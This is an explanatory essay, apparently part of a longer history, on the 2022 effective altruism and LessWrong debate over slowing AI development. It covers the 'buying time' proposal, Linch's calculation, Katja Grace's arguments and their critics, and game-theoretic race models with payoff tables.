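
Around 10 August, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked in *Slowing down AI progress?* what the movement's consensus was on slowing AI, and whether doing so would be a good solution or a desperate one. The user felt anxious about AI and had found only one recent blog post on the subject. Nobody who answered described a consensus or pointed to a document that did. One person doubted that effective altruists could do much to slow AI but thought a few should look into it. Others suggested paying for investigative journalism or supporting campaigns for treaties.

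The most useful answer proposed studying earlier cases of restraint, such as the rules on editing human embryos, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Antarctic Treaty. Researchers could ask who had paid for each technology, who stood to gain from it, and whether the public had played much part in restricting it. Another reader suggested also studying how governments checked compliance. In August 2022 these were still only suggestions.

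### The proposal to buy time

In November, Larsen and colleagues proposed that about half of all alignment researchers should work on buying time, up from the fifth they guessed already did. They thought about 30% of the people who recruited newcomers should do so too. A few months earlier, they had been telling nearly every technically skilled newcomer to work on the core problems of alignment.

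Their main argument was that a year's delay gives an extra year to everyone in the field, while a new researcher adds only one person's work. They thought that the best alignment researchers might be worth 50 to 100 times as much as the median one, and that most people would never be among the best. A median researcher might therefore do more by giving the best ones a little more time than by working alongside them. They thought a typical graduate of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, could probably write a good paper illustrating a known danger or organise a useful meeting, but they did not expect that person to make a major conceptual advance. In their view, people with promising ideas about alignment should keep working on them.

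They thought that the date of AGI depended largely on how worried the companies' leaders and researchers were, and on whether those people had anything practical they could do about it. Accordingly, much of their list consisted of ways to inform the companies or to give them something to adopt:

- Meetings between company staff and outsiders. Wasil and Jimenez had recently run a one-day strategy retreat with a few people from AI companies.
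- Agreements between companies on what to publish, and efforts to keep track of new developers.
- Tests for dangerous behaviour, such as those that Beth Barnes's team was building. An alarming result might persuade several companies to delay, perhaps by years.
- Papers that make an abstract worry precise, such as Alex Turner's on why the best strategies for many goals involve gaining power.

They considered eight objections. Larsen thought the strongest was that slowing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could let a less careful company build AGI first. The writers' best guess was that these companies and a few others had a lead of more than six months. They would accept a lower chance that the first company to build AGI would use a solution to alignment in return for a higher chance that somebody would find one, because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution at all. This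 answers Alexander's preference for careful companies, but only for people who think, as the three writers did, that current approaches are unlikely to work.

The essay received about 100 points on each forum, far fewer than lc's, and much criticism. Oliver Habryka thought the world would become a lot worse if many people followed its advice, although he considered buying time one of the best uses of his own career. He feared that a community devoted to persuasion would be tempted to exaggerate or lie and gradually lose its ability to think clearly. He also expected that many efforts to buy time would bring AGI closer, because people who hear how powerful AGI will be often want to help build it to have a say in how it is used. Talented people had already joined AI companies to gain influence over them, and in his view they had mainly sped the companies up.

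A user called TW123 shared the worry about inexperienced people but did not think the community could avoid policy and persuasion. TW123 argued that somebody had to try to spread the habits of dangerous industries that take accidents seriously, such as watching for unexpected behaviour and distrusting simple explanations of failures. Habryka replied that such habits do little for organisations whose incentives prevent them from considering new arguments.

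The researcher Jan Kulveit commented more harshly on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay, Akash's *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). He thought anyone the essay could persuade to switch was probably a poor fit for the work. The three writers seemed to him to have reinvented AI governance under another name without learning what people in that field already knew. They had admitted having little experience of governance, but they proposed redirecting almost a third of all alignment researchers.

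On 12 November the same three people, two of them under forum names, published *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022), a list of projects that was more specific about the work. Larsen also had a separate list of technical projects that needed collaborators. *Ways to buy time* listed first new materials explaining the arguments that AI could cause extinction. The highest-rated reply came from Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who was "quite a bit more pessimistic" about moving alignment researchers into this work.

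### Linch's sum

The multiplier argument shows what a delay would be worth but not how hard it would be to achieve. In the comments on Akash's copy, a user called Linch estimated that there were roughly 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to advance AI. By this naive calculation, buying time was 100 times less efficient than alignment research, and a person should switch to buying time only if they were 100 times better at it. Linch suspected that this reasoning was missing something and asked what it was.

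The ratio is right if AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, and if a person who spends a year buying time keeps one capabilities researcher from working for that year. Progress then falls by one part in 30,000, which delays AGI by about 18 minutes. If 300 alignment researchers each gain 18 minutes, they gain about a hundredth of a year of one person's work in total, compared with the whole year the same person would have contributed by doing alignment research instead.

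A user called Max Clarke suggested that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and perhaps 3,000 were really advancing AI. The ratio is still 100 to one, but Clarke added that the other 270 alignment researchers might try to influence the 3,000. Each would have about eleven people to influence, and little would be lost if they gave up their own research.

Another user, Emrik, thought that the 30,000 should drop out of the comparison because they make both kinds of work less likely to succeed. An average member of a field of 300 does about 0.3% of its work, so they break even if they delay AGI by 0.3% of the time they spend trying, or a little over a day per year. That target is correct, but as Linch replied, the 30,000 still affect how hard it is to reach. Companies would happily adopt an alignment method that was as easy to install as a free software package, but a request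 to stop building AGI goes against their interests and meets more resistance as more people gain a stake in it. Emrik accepted this and added that a larger field also contains more people a good argument could reach.

Linch's figures vary widely depending on what a year spent buying time achieves. The table does not account for anyone replacing the people who stop.

| Result of one person's year of buying time | Delay to AGI | Alignment research gained |
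|---|---|---|
| One capabilities researcher stops for a year | 18 minutes | 0.01 person-years |
| 100 stop for a year | 1.2 days | 1 person-year |
| Ten stop for ten years | 1.2 days | 1 person-year |
| One decision holds up the whole field for a month | 1 month | 25 person-years |

Linch's calculation is therefore a strong argument against persuading researchers to quit one at a time, which is roughly what lc had proposed. If AGI were ten years away, someone doing this would have to persuade ten people to leave the field for good in each year of work just to make up for that year. If those ten moved into alignment, they would contribute 100 person-years of research, a hundred times what alignment would gain from the delay. On these assumptions, a persuasive person should recruit for alignment and treat the delay as a small bonus.

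The estimate is a much weaker argument against seeking a decision that affects everybody, such as an agreement not to publish a certain kind of result, because the number of people a decision affects is a poor guide to how hard it is to obtain. Larsen and colleagues had mostly proposed to influence decisions of this sort. They roughly calculated that an hour spent buying time would produce between 1.5 and 5 hours of alignment research, after adjusting for quality, whereas Linch's method gives about half a minute. Larsen and colleagues were still revising their calculation and had not published it.

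Their figure looks too high for the number of people they wanted to move. Raising the share of 300 researchers who work on buying time from a fifth to half means moving 90 people. If each achieved 1.5 to 5 person-years of extra research a year, together they would delay AGI by five to eighteen months for every year they worked. At the upper end, AGI would never arrive, because each year of work would delay it by more than a year. The adjustment for quality lowers these delays somewhat, since the essay counts an hour of research close to AGI as worth more than an hour now. Later recruits would probably also achieve less than the first, so a high figure might be right only for a few people.

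Linch's calculation also assumes that researchers are equally productive and that attempts to buy time do no harm. If Clarke is right that about 30 people do most of the useful work, the median alignment researcher contributes far less than 0.3% and could break even with a delay of much less than a day. But Clarke thought that careless attempts could do harm, by gaining no time and making mainstream researchers less willing to cooperate later. A failed alignment project usually just produces nothing. RobertM, another commenter, was less sure that alignment research was the safer choice, since many advances in capabilities had come from work that began as alignment research.

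When Emrik first read the essay, they wrote that its sentence about giving the whole community an extra year had changed their mind more and faster than any other sentence ever had. They later added that they had become substantially less optimistic about buying time but still thought it a high priority to look into.

### Wentworth and Larsen

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, later discussed the proposal with Larsen, while Wasil moderated. Wentworth thought the essay gave the impression of people running around spreading the news that AI was dangerous. He wanted them to begin by asking which specific people should take which specific actions. He argued that a company selling software to hospitals should find out who decides what each hospital buys and talk to that person, rather than advertise in medical magazines. Similarly, someone who wants an AI company to publish less should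 identify the few people who control publication and take them through the reasoning in detail. Wentworth thought this approach accounted for 80% of the value of buying time.

Larsen largely agreed but still saw value in talking to ordinary employees. He believed OpenAI had only about a hundred of them, so good arguments would reach its leaders. Wentworth conceded that a hundred people was few enough to talk to all of them, but he doubted this was among the best uses of anyone's time. He compared it to spending a week making a slow program 0.3% faster without first finding the part that could make it twice as fast. Larsen thought he was probably making mistakes of this kind himself.

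When Wasil asked for a concrete story, Larsen imagined a junior employee at OpenAI testing a model during training. The employee sees it rapidly becoming far more intelligent than any human, stops the training and takes the results to the company's leaders. They warn DeepMind, both companies stop, and they use the AIs they already have to solve alignment before anyone else catches up, which Larsen guessed would take about six months. The story depends on the employee understanding the danger and the leaders listening.

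Wentworth thought Larsen's real aim was a company whose staff would act sensibly at every level, and that this would be very hard to achieve. In a large organisation, people cannot follow one another's work closely, so managers reward whatever they can easily see. He gave the example of Google engineers who build new features to win promotion while serious faults go unrepaired. Safety tests could suffer from the same problem, because if passing a test lets a team release its product, the team has a reason to build something that passes, whether or not it is safe. Secret tests and rewards for finding new failures would help a little. A rule against publishing advances in capabilities, which was the main thing Larsen wanted from OpenAI at the time, is easier to enforce because everyone can see when somebody breaks it.

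Their discussion raised a further doubt about the plan to have the less successful alignment researchers buy time. One reader feared that OpenAI's employees would meet people with no good ideas about alignment and conclude that those who worried about AI did not know what they were talking about. Another thought Wentworth put too much weight on specific decisions, and would rather have one project manager who really understood the difficulty of alignment than five who each agreed to delay some publications by six months.

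Wentworth also doubted that convincing powerful people of the danger would necessarily slow anything down. Elon Musk, one of the community's first prominent converts, responded by helping to found OpenAI. Larsen accepted that persuasion could backfire this way, but he was mainly interested in companies already trying to build AGI. lc had likewise argued that talking to researchers already building AGI did not risk attracting power-hungry people to it. That reply works for private conversations inside DeepMind or OpenAI, but is much less reassuring about a public campaign, which would also reach people who had not yet thought of building AGI.

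## Katja Grace's argument that the idea was dismissed too quickly

Katja Grace had no strong view on whether anybody should try to slow any AI research. She thought that the first guess, before anyone looks closely, should be a strong "probably", and that people should think for a while before ruling out such a large range of actions. In her experience, they usually answered "of course not" and then avoided the subject. She ended her essay by saying that she could go either way on slowing AI in the near term, though she tentatively guessed that it was a good idea. Some readers took the essay as a call to slow AI, which was more than she had claimed. In the comments on Grace's own copy of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called Sharmake agreed with the particular arguments but disagreed with the essay's thrust, "That we should slow down AI".

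She was still undecided in 2023. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, she said she had lately been thinking mostly about whether slowing AI was good and what it should look like. Delaying the training of a new model, for instance, might have different effects from delaying its release.

Grace used "slowing AI" broadly, for anything from a general slowdown to a halt in one category of work. She granted that people already thought seriously about parts of this, such as differential progress. But it seemed to her that they winced at the phrase "slowing AI" and considered only the versions that went by another name, though she said this diagnosis might be unfair.

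### Two standards of ambition

Grace said that perhaps her strongest view was that people should be equally ambitious about alignment and delay. Alignment researchers hoped to design an acceptably safe version of a machine that could take over the world, and to do it before anyone else designed a dangerous one. Grace thought it far from obvious that slowing AI was much harder than that. If people had always treated alignment the way they treated slowing AI, she wrote, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up, and there would be no AI safety community.

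One forum reader thought the community's vocabulary contributed to the dismissal. People who call themselves the "AGI alignment community" have already chosen alignment as the remedy, so the reader proposed naming the community after the risk instead.

A LessWrong commenter objected to the invented dialogue that opens Grace's essay, in which the same "we" sets out to build a godlike AI and then balks at persuading people to stop. The commenter argued that enormously rich companies, and never the safety community, were building that AI, while a few enthusiasts on the sidelines studied how to direct it toward a chosen goal. If the enthusiasts founded their own company, the commenter said, it would come fifth and bring AGI forward by about six weeks.

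This is a fairer description of 2022 than of the community's early years, when MIRI hoped to work out the design of a safe superintelligence itself. It does matter to Grace's comparison, because an alignment researcher can add a method to a project that a company is already paying for, and the company has some reason to want it. Anyone who tries to slow AI has to work against that company's plans. People could therefore have expected delay to be harder without being prejudiced against it. But the companies' money does not give researchers a way to control a machine more capable than they are, so the commenter has not shown that alignment is the easier problem.

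Another commenter argued that if doubling the speed of safety research takes fewer resources than halving the speed of AI progress, people with limited resources should always choose to speed up safety research, which would also avoid making an enemy of an entire industry. The commenter did not estimate either amount, and Linch's calculation the month before had shown how much the answer depends on the method of delay. Rohin Shah, whom Sharmake quoted, gave a reason he said was specific to him. He had limited resources and thought he could do more good by getting developers to use good alignment techniques than by trying to prevent AGI. That is a good reason for an alignment researcher to leave the work of slowing AI to others, but it does not explain why almost nobody else was doing it.

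### Technologies that people held back

Grace thought many people saw technology as a path the world has to follow, so that trying to slow any part of it would be both futile and extreme. She related this to Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", according to which humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. The conjecture includes no timeline, so it could be true even if people were able to delay a particular technology by fifty years.

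Her first examples were machines that nobody wants, such as one that spreads caviar on roads. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the world whenever its owner asked it to do something, she argued, it would be just as useless to its owner. Somebody might build it by mistake, but there would be no economic force pulling them towards it. She recognised that developers might not see things this way. They might be wrong about the danger, or they might care more about a chance at scientific success than about a disaster some years off. She therefore turned to technologies that she guessed were worth a lot of money and that people had nonetheless held back out of concern for safety or ethics:

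- In medicine, she pointed to vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, and to the people who died while Covid vaccines went through their trials.
- In energy, she listed nuclear power and fracking.
- In genetics, she listed modified foods, gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population) and early work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.
- In human reproduction, she listed cloning and genetic modification.
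- Among weapons, she listed nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical ones, though she wondered whether these were simply not very useful.
- She also included new recreational drugs and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.
- For research on people, she used her own experience. Complying with ethics and data rules had taken perhaps more than half of the effort in a survey she had recently run.

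According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people worldwide every year. If so, one country's regulator held up a potentially very valuable medicine for about three decades. The death toll gives an idea of how valuable a vaccine might have been, but nobody knows how many deaths the ban caused, because the trials might not have produced a vaccine that worked.

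Human cloning is a closer parallel to AI because it involves rivalry between countries. Grace thought that cloning and genetically modifying people would make a country more competitive, yet to her knowledge hardly any country pursued either, even without an explicit agreement to refrain. When a scientist in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies, he went to prison. The parallel is weaker in that the rewards would take longer to arrive. A country that produced more capable children would wait about twenty years for them to start work, whereas an AI company can sell access to a new model within months. The ban on editing embryos also survived one scientist breaking it, while people who fear AGI worry that a single developer breaking a ban could be enough to kill everyone.

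Grace also described a delay that happened without anyone trying to slow the technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. If people could neglect penicillin for eleven years despite that need, economic incentives may be weaker than they look.

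In the 2023 interview, Grace pointed out that people who call AI unstoppable because it is so valuable often also complain that drug regulators hold up valuable medicines over tiny concerns. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea replied that her examples seemed to be mostly good technologies slowed by too much caution, and asked whether anybody had successfully slowed a dangerous one.

Grace answered with the example of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Some scientists had been putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Somebody realised that if the bacteria spread from person to person, they might spread cancer too. A group of scientists called for a moratorium, which held even though many of their colleagues opposed it. The conference then sorted experiments into classes by risk, with precautions for each and a ban on the riskiest.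 Grace did not know how dangerous the experiments were, but that hardly matters for her argument, since she was looking for cases in which people gave up something valuable because they thought it was dangerous.

LessWrong readers also objected that governments had restricted nuclear power, the useful part of nuclear technology, while building thousands of weapons. If AI went the same way, they argued, the world would lose many of the benefits and still get military systems that plan against human opponents. Grace had called nuclear non-proliferation an impressive piece of coordination. One reader replied that five states had the bomb before the treaty and about four more acquired it afterwards. In this reader's view, that counted as success only because a few extra nuclear states had not ended the world. The treaty would have come too late if the first nuclear explosion had set the atmosphere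 on fire.

Another reader suggested that technologies are easier to hold back before people depend on them. Genetically modified crops were new when governments restricted them, so nobody had to give up much straight away. Fossil fuels are hard to replace because the economy already runs on them. By this test, AI would have been easier to slow in 2022 than after businesses came to rely on it.

Grace's list shows that caution can outweigh a strong economic incentive. It doesn't show how often this happens, because she looked for cases where caution had won. One commenter replied that people did pursue fire, swords and longbows. A host of the podcast Hear This Idea observed that there is also a bias in the other direction. People may overlook technologies that were never developed, just as they notice a new book on a shelf more easily than one that nobody ever put there.

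### Ordinary ways to slow AI

Grace listed eleven milder alternatives to terrorism or an implausible global agreement. The first was not to devote one's own life or millions of dollars to AI progress. People could also try to persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to stop. If that failed, they could negotiate with them, offer to pay them or criticise them in public. They could also help worried researchers act together, or move investment from ever larger models to projects that might explain how the models work.

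Grace also suggested that AI companies could agree to take certain steps in well-defined situations, such as pausing a line of research, as the biologists at Asilomar had done. Governments could restrict the production of and trade in computing hardware. A journal could check a result, announce its acceptance of the paper and record who had made the discovery first, but keep the details secret. Grace took this idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues, who tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. Some of them sent papers to journals to establish that they were first, and asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Szilard also suggested giving money to scientists who temporarily gave up the credit, though Grace was not sure that anybody had tried it.

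Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, read the essay through the forum post by peterhartree and replied within hours. He agreed with many of Grace's points but thought the title did not match the contents. Reducing investment in computing, restraining deployment, agreeing on best practices and raising the alarm seemed to him very different things, many of which were already happening. He would have kept "slowing down AI" for something like reducing the rate at which the world's best or average AI capabilities improve, regardless of deployment. He agreed that there was little work on slowing AI in that sense, but thought many of Grace's arguments were really about whether AI policy in general was feasible and worthwhile.

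By Brundage's definition, restricting the supply of chips or having a journal keep new methods secret would slow AI. An agreement to test models more carefully before release would slow AI only if it also delayed research. Another user, Seo Sanghyeon, asked whether it would, since a company that releases less should earn less and have less to spend on the next model.

On 25 December Brundage answered that most of the progress in cheap computing had come from general semiconductor improvements, video games, and more modest AI products such as speech recognition, rather than from the release of the most powerful models. He added that DeepMind was useful to Google mainly through work that was not at the frontier, and that Google seemed willing to treat it as a long-term investment. He also thought that companies could show much more restraint without stopping all releases or seriously harming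 their interests, because safety work was held back mainly by a shortage of good ideas and people to carry them out.

He warned that the link between releases and progress might grow stronger as data centres made up more of the chip maker Nvidia's revenue. Data centres already brought in more than half of that revenue, and their share rose much further over the next few years, largely because companies wanted chips to train and run language models. Seo's reasoning therefore fits the years after 2022 better than Brundage's, and restraining deployment became harder to distinguish from slowing AI.

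Brundage was right that Grace made her case easier by covering a wide range of actions. Evidence that companies can agree on best practices does little to show that they could halt a type of research. But she was arguing against people who dismissed the whole range at once, and even a good objection to a worldwide ban is no reason to reject a journal that withholds technical details.

### Not eating sand

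Grace thought many people had too narrow an idea of how large numbers of people come to behave alike. They imagined coordination as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by breaking an agreement whatever the others do, so only a treaty or extraordinary virtue could hold everyone back. But the whole world coordinates on eating hardly any sand, for example, and needs no treaty to do it. Almost nobody would benefit from eating sand, so people only have to know what it is.

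Her other examples relied on social pressure. Many people think Victorian clothes are more beautiful than modern ones but do not wear them in the street because it is not done. Political correctness can spread even when few people agree with the reasons for a rule. If people get into trouble for not condemning violations, they start condemning them, which puts more pressure on everyone else.

Grace thought all of this could apply to AI. If building it would be bad even for the builder, good information might be enough to prevent it, as with sand. She also made payoff models in which a developer can be better off holding back. If many people merely disapproved of AI research, fewer would go into it, and even some who were not worried themselves would stay out. Governments with similar interests might pass similar laws without any central agreement.

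A LessWrong commenter thought sand was the wrong comparison because eating a little sand has no benefit, while making an AI 1% better than the best existing one usually produces prettier pictures or better predictions of protein structure, and nobody dies. This pattern holds until an AI becomes able to kill everyone, and nobody knows when that will be. If 99 laboratories think the next step is too dangerous and one does not, that one can take it unless a central authority stops it.

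The commenter is right that information alone would not be enough, because the laboratories could all know the same facts and still disagree about the next 1%. Social pressure can work even if they disagree. The last laboratory needs staff, suppliers of chips and customers, and it will struggle if most of those people disapprove of its work. How well this works depends on how many violations people can tolerate. A few people in Victorian dress do no harm to the custom or to anyone else. With AI, pressure that stopped most projects might gain some time but could not remove the danger.

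### Betrayal and the word "we"

Friends of the AI companies worried that pushing for slower progress would be "defection", the game theory term for betraying a partner. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also lead AI researchers to see the safety community as enemies or Luddites.

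Grace rejected the moral claim that pushing for a slowdown would betray AI researchers. She argued that they presumably do not want to destroy the world, and many of them agree that AI might do so, so asking them for caution is cooperative. They also have no right to endanger everyone else, in her view. She found it a strange sort of cooperation if safety researchers were afraid to say what they wanted while their partners built dangerous AI. If people feared retaliation, she thought they should say "we might get punished" instead of "we shouldn't defect", since talking about betrayal might even provoke the reaction they feared. She compared this to calling time with friends "cheating on my partner", which may well make the partner start to feel hurt, although there is nothing wrong with seeing friends.

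Grace acknowledged that the question would be harder if the researchers were confident they would not destroy the world and she disagreed. But about half of the researchers in her survey were more pessimistic than she was, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5–10%. She doubted that any responsible person could be very confident in those circumstances.

Lizka, who selected the essay for special attention on the Effective Altruism Forum, had never come across this argument before. The argument deals well with the word "defection", but Byrnes had mainly been predicting how people would react. Researchers who feel attacked may stop listening even if they have no right to feel that way. Another forum user, Ramiro, mentioned a drawback of the existing arrangement. When a developer says it is worried about safety and then releases a product without having solved the problem,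 outsiders are tempted to conclude that the developer is either insincere or willing to risk catastrophe.

Grace also asked who "we" were in sentences such as "if we ask for regulation, it might harm our relationships with AI companies". She thought speakers usually meant the AI safety community, the United States, themselves, or themselves and their readers. Even if campaigning to slow AI would betray a friendship between safety and capabilities researchers, she argued, only people in that friendship could betray it. Billions of other people also have a stake in whether AI kills everyone, and some of them could campaign without betraying anybody.

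She thought Americans made a similar mistake about countries. Suppose the United States would gladly restrict AI but fears that China would race ahead. China is then in an excellent position, because it could propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to accept. Grace suggested telling people in China about this. She had just written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, perhaps a hundred had replied, and the exchanges had felt much like corresponding with Americans.

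Handing the work to outsiders would only partly protect the friendship, because outsiders would probably learn the case for slowing AI from members of the safety community, and AI researchers could easily find that out. In the 2023 interview, Grace still liked the idea of informing many well-meaning people in different positions, since each might see opportunities that she could not, but she called this speculative.

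### Clumsy regulation

Grace had another answer to the complaint that officials did not understand advanced AI. She thought their ignorance hardly mattered if the aim was to slow a broad area of activity, which poorly informed regulations do every day, usually by accident. Making a car run well takes a lot of knowledge about cars, but almost anyone can stop one from running. In the same way, the public had held back genetic engineering without knowing how it worked.

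Grace also rejected the charge that she opposed technology. She wrote that people who love technology should love the good kinds and avoid the bad ones, and that an AI likely to destroy the world is as bad as a technology can be. She argued that leaving such an AI out of a technological utopia is no more Luddite than refusing radioactive toothpaste.

A LessWrong commenter who wanted efforts to slow AI to succeed saw a conflict between these two arguments. A regulator that cannot tell dangerous AI from other AI will hold back both, including many of the technologies that Grace said a lover of technology should want. The commenter thought this might still be worth it to prevent extinction, but that it would be much more Luddite than refusing radioactive toothpaste and that people would have legitimate reasons to oppose it. The commenter also saw a risk if regulators could tell the difference,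 because marking out the dangerous research would show ambitious researchers where to find the exciting work.

The two arguments are consistent if blunt regulation is used only when nobody can write a better rule. Grace did not state this condition, and she did not estimate how much good technology would be lost.

Blunt rules may also fail to slow the right thing. One commenter guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would turn from building larger models to inventing better algorithms. Shah imagined a public campaign that led to limits on computing for "AGI companies". Those limits might bind the companies with AGI safety teams but miss others that were sceptical of the idea of AGI and said they were only building powerful tools. Grace's car analogy fits such cases poorly, because a car has no competitors that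 speed up when it stops. Grace tentatively expected even poorly aimed efforts to slow AI on balance.

A later essay, *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, more directly attacked the plan to slow AI through burdensome regulation. It criticised campaigners for assuming that slower development would necessarily be more careful. Rules can take up a company's time without improving its safety work, and safety researchers may have to fill in the same forms as everyone else. If a rule slows alignment research as much as it slows AI, it delays AGI without allowing any more progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

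### What counts as "robustly good"

Near the end of her essay, Grace distinguished between actions that are good on almost any view and actions that are good only if a complicated theory is right, and terrible if it is wrong. She put slowing dangerous technology in the first group and speeding up an arms race between superpowers in the second. She argued that the less thought people have given to a decision, the more they should favour actions in the first, safer group. Someone who has just thought of borrowing a lot of money for a fancy car should probably not do it, though after a month's thought they might have good reason to believe that theirs is the rare case where it makes sense. Grace thought many people had immediately adopted the complicated theory about AI and then stopped thinking.

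The LessWrong user ThomasW replied that what counts as robustly good depends on who is judging. Many people close to the American government would say that staying ahead of China in every technology is obviously good. To them, the idea that AI might kill everyone is the complicated theory, and acting on it would be terrible if it were wrong. They could use Grace's rule to justify speeding AI up, which made ThomasW suspicious of the rule.

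Other users objected that every government wants more power for its own country, and that people elsewhere would hardly call this robustly good. One thought ThomasW was rejecting a claim simply because a small and powerful group disagreed with it. ThomasW then withdrew part of the argument because it would count against every way of reasoning, since any of them can lead people with false beliefs to do bad things.

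ThomasW still thought the passage would persuade only people who already believed that slowing AI was robustly good, and who therefore didn't need it. The other side answered that Grace was writing for people who feared extinction from AI, and that people often fail to notice what follows from their own beliefs. ThomasW eventually agreed with most of this.

Even Grace's intended readers disagreed about an assumption in the passage. Shah also feared extinction from AI, but he thought that slowing it might increase the danger by building up an overhang, so for him it was one of the actions that depend on a theory being right. Grace's rule still applies to the people she was complaining about, who had never thought about it that far.

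### The can't-do attitude

Grace compared her conversations about slowing AI to asking a friend to go to the beach. Some friends will find a way to go even without towels or transport. Others say a parcel is coming, it might be windy and their jacket needs washing, and once you have dealt with all that, they point out that it is nearly dinner time. She called this a "can't do attitude". The people she spoke to did not seem to want slowing AI to be reasonable, and they treated each difficulty as a reason to drop the subject.

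This may describe some conversations well, but it cannot show that any particular objection is wrong, because the obstacles people raise are sometimes real. The commenter who saw a conflict in Grace's views on regulation admitted to sounding very "can't do", but said they were looking for problems because they thought the work was crucial and wanted it to go well.

She suspected that the attitude came partly from dislike of conflict, fear of seeming a Luddite, hope of living to see a utopia, and pleasure in the work. Working out how to make new minds out of mathematics is so deep and fascinating that it can be hard to feel that one should not do it. To people who hoped AI would extend their lives, she replied that narrower systems might do a lot for medicine and ageing without AGI, though she noted that others disagreed.

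She also thought that people who worried about AI tended to treat any force greater than zero as overwhelming. In her account, they counted a temporary delay as no delay, and called a regulation worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. They also treated small economic incentives to build AI as irresistible but ignored small disincentives. This describes some of the arguments of 2022 fairly well, including the argument that restraint is pointless because others will catch up in two years. Grace warned that it was "very possibly an unfair diagnosis", and she was not sure that all the motives she suspected, taken together, explained why people had thought so little about slowing AI.

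Some readers had other explanations. One suggested that people in the AI safety community had little experience of politics, felt uncomfortable with it and had a low opinion of what governments could do. They might also have assumed that they should stick to what they were best at. Another thought that for some people the silence was simply prudent, because even associating with anyone who wanted to suppress AI research could hurt their careers. A third asked what exactly would happen to a person who organised a protest outside DeepMind, and who would do it, which was the sort of practical question that Grace wanted people to ask.

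## Whether AI development is a race

People who feared that Facebook or China would build AGI first usually called the situation an arms race and assumed that each side had to hurry. Grace thought they had not looked carefully at the game they were describing. She wrote down three simple games in which two players choose whether to build something, and compared what each player should do.

### Three games

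In Grace's model of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who ends the round with more weapons takes all ten of the other's units. Each cell below gives Player 1's result, then Player 2's.

| Arms race | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 builds | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| Player 1 holds back | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 does better by building whatever Player 2 does, since −1 is better than −10 if Player 2 builds, and 9 is better than 0 if Player 2 doesn't. Player 2 is in the same position, so both build, and each ends up one unit worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a real arms race it is played repeatedly.

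In what Grace called the "suicide race", building still costs one unit, but if anybody builds, both players lose everything.

| Suicide race | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 builds | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| Player 1 holds back | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

Now building is never the better choice. If Player 2 builds, Player 1 is doomed anyway and would only lose one more unit by building too. Grace concluded that people who think powerful misaligned AI means near-certain death have no reason to race just because other developers exist.

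Few people are that pessimistic, so she added a game in which building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. If the players survive, they get the results of the ordinary arms race. The expected results are therefore halfway between those of the other two games.

| Safety-or-suicide race | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| Player 1 holds back | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

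A player should now do whatever the other does, because building scores −6 rather than −10 against a rival who builds, and holding back scores 0 rather than −1 against a rival who holds back. This makes it a coordination game, like the one with the two drivers on a narrow road, except that both players much prefer the stable outcome in which both hold back. Grace did not think a player should hold back just in the hope of reaching that outcome when the rival was known to be racing. But holding back while also talking to the rival seemed to her a good strategy in theory.

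### When building pays

Grace said that she made up the numbers, and human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of a research project. She did not calculate how the best choice changes with other numbers, so the calculations below extend her payoffs but are not hers.

A player who builds alone spends 1, then gains 10 if all goes well, but every player loses D if building causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the builder's expected result is 9 − (D + 10)p. With Grace's D of 10, this falls to zero when p reaches 45%. If D is 100, it falls to zero at about 8%, which is within the range of the median estimate of extinction risk in Grace's survey.

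If the rival is going to build anyway, however, a player who holds back loses 10 if there is no catastrophe and D if there is. A player who joins loses 1 either way, plus D if there is a catastrophe. Joining is therefore better by 9 − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 90%, even for someone who thinks extinction is a million times worse than losing the race. The size of D doesn't matter because the player faces the same risk of catastrophe either way.

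That result depends on the assumption in Grace's tables that two builders are no more dangerous than one. Suppose a second builder adds q to the chance of catastrophe, perhaps because each hurries to stay ahead of the other. Joining is then worthwhile only while 9 − 10p is greater than qD, where D is the loss from a catastrophe. If p is 10% and D is 100, joining stops being worthwhile when it adds eight percentage points of risk. If D is 1,000, 0.8 points is enough.

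A second builder could also make the world safer by being more careful than its rival and finishing first. In that case q is negative, and a large D becomes a reason to join. Scott Alexander preferred careful companies because he hoped for this outcome. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more it matters whether joining raises or lowers the risk, compared with who wins the ten units.

In practice, nobody knows for certain what a rival will do. The table shows how likely the rival must be to build before a player should build too, assuming that a second builder adds no risk.

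| Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophe costs 10 | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Build in any case | Build in any case | 11% |
| 10% | Build in any case | 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 20% | 92% | 99% |

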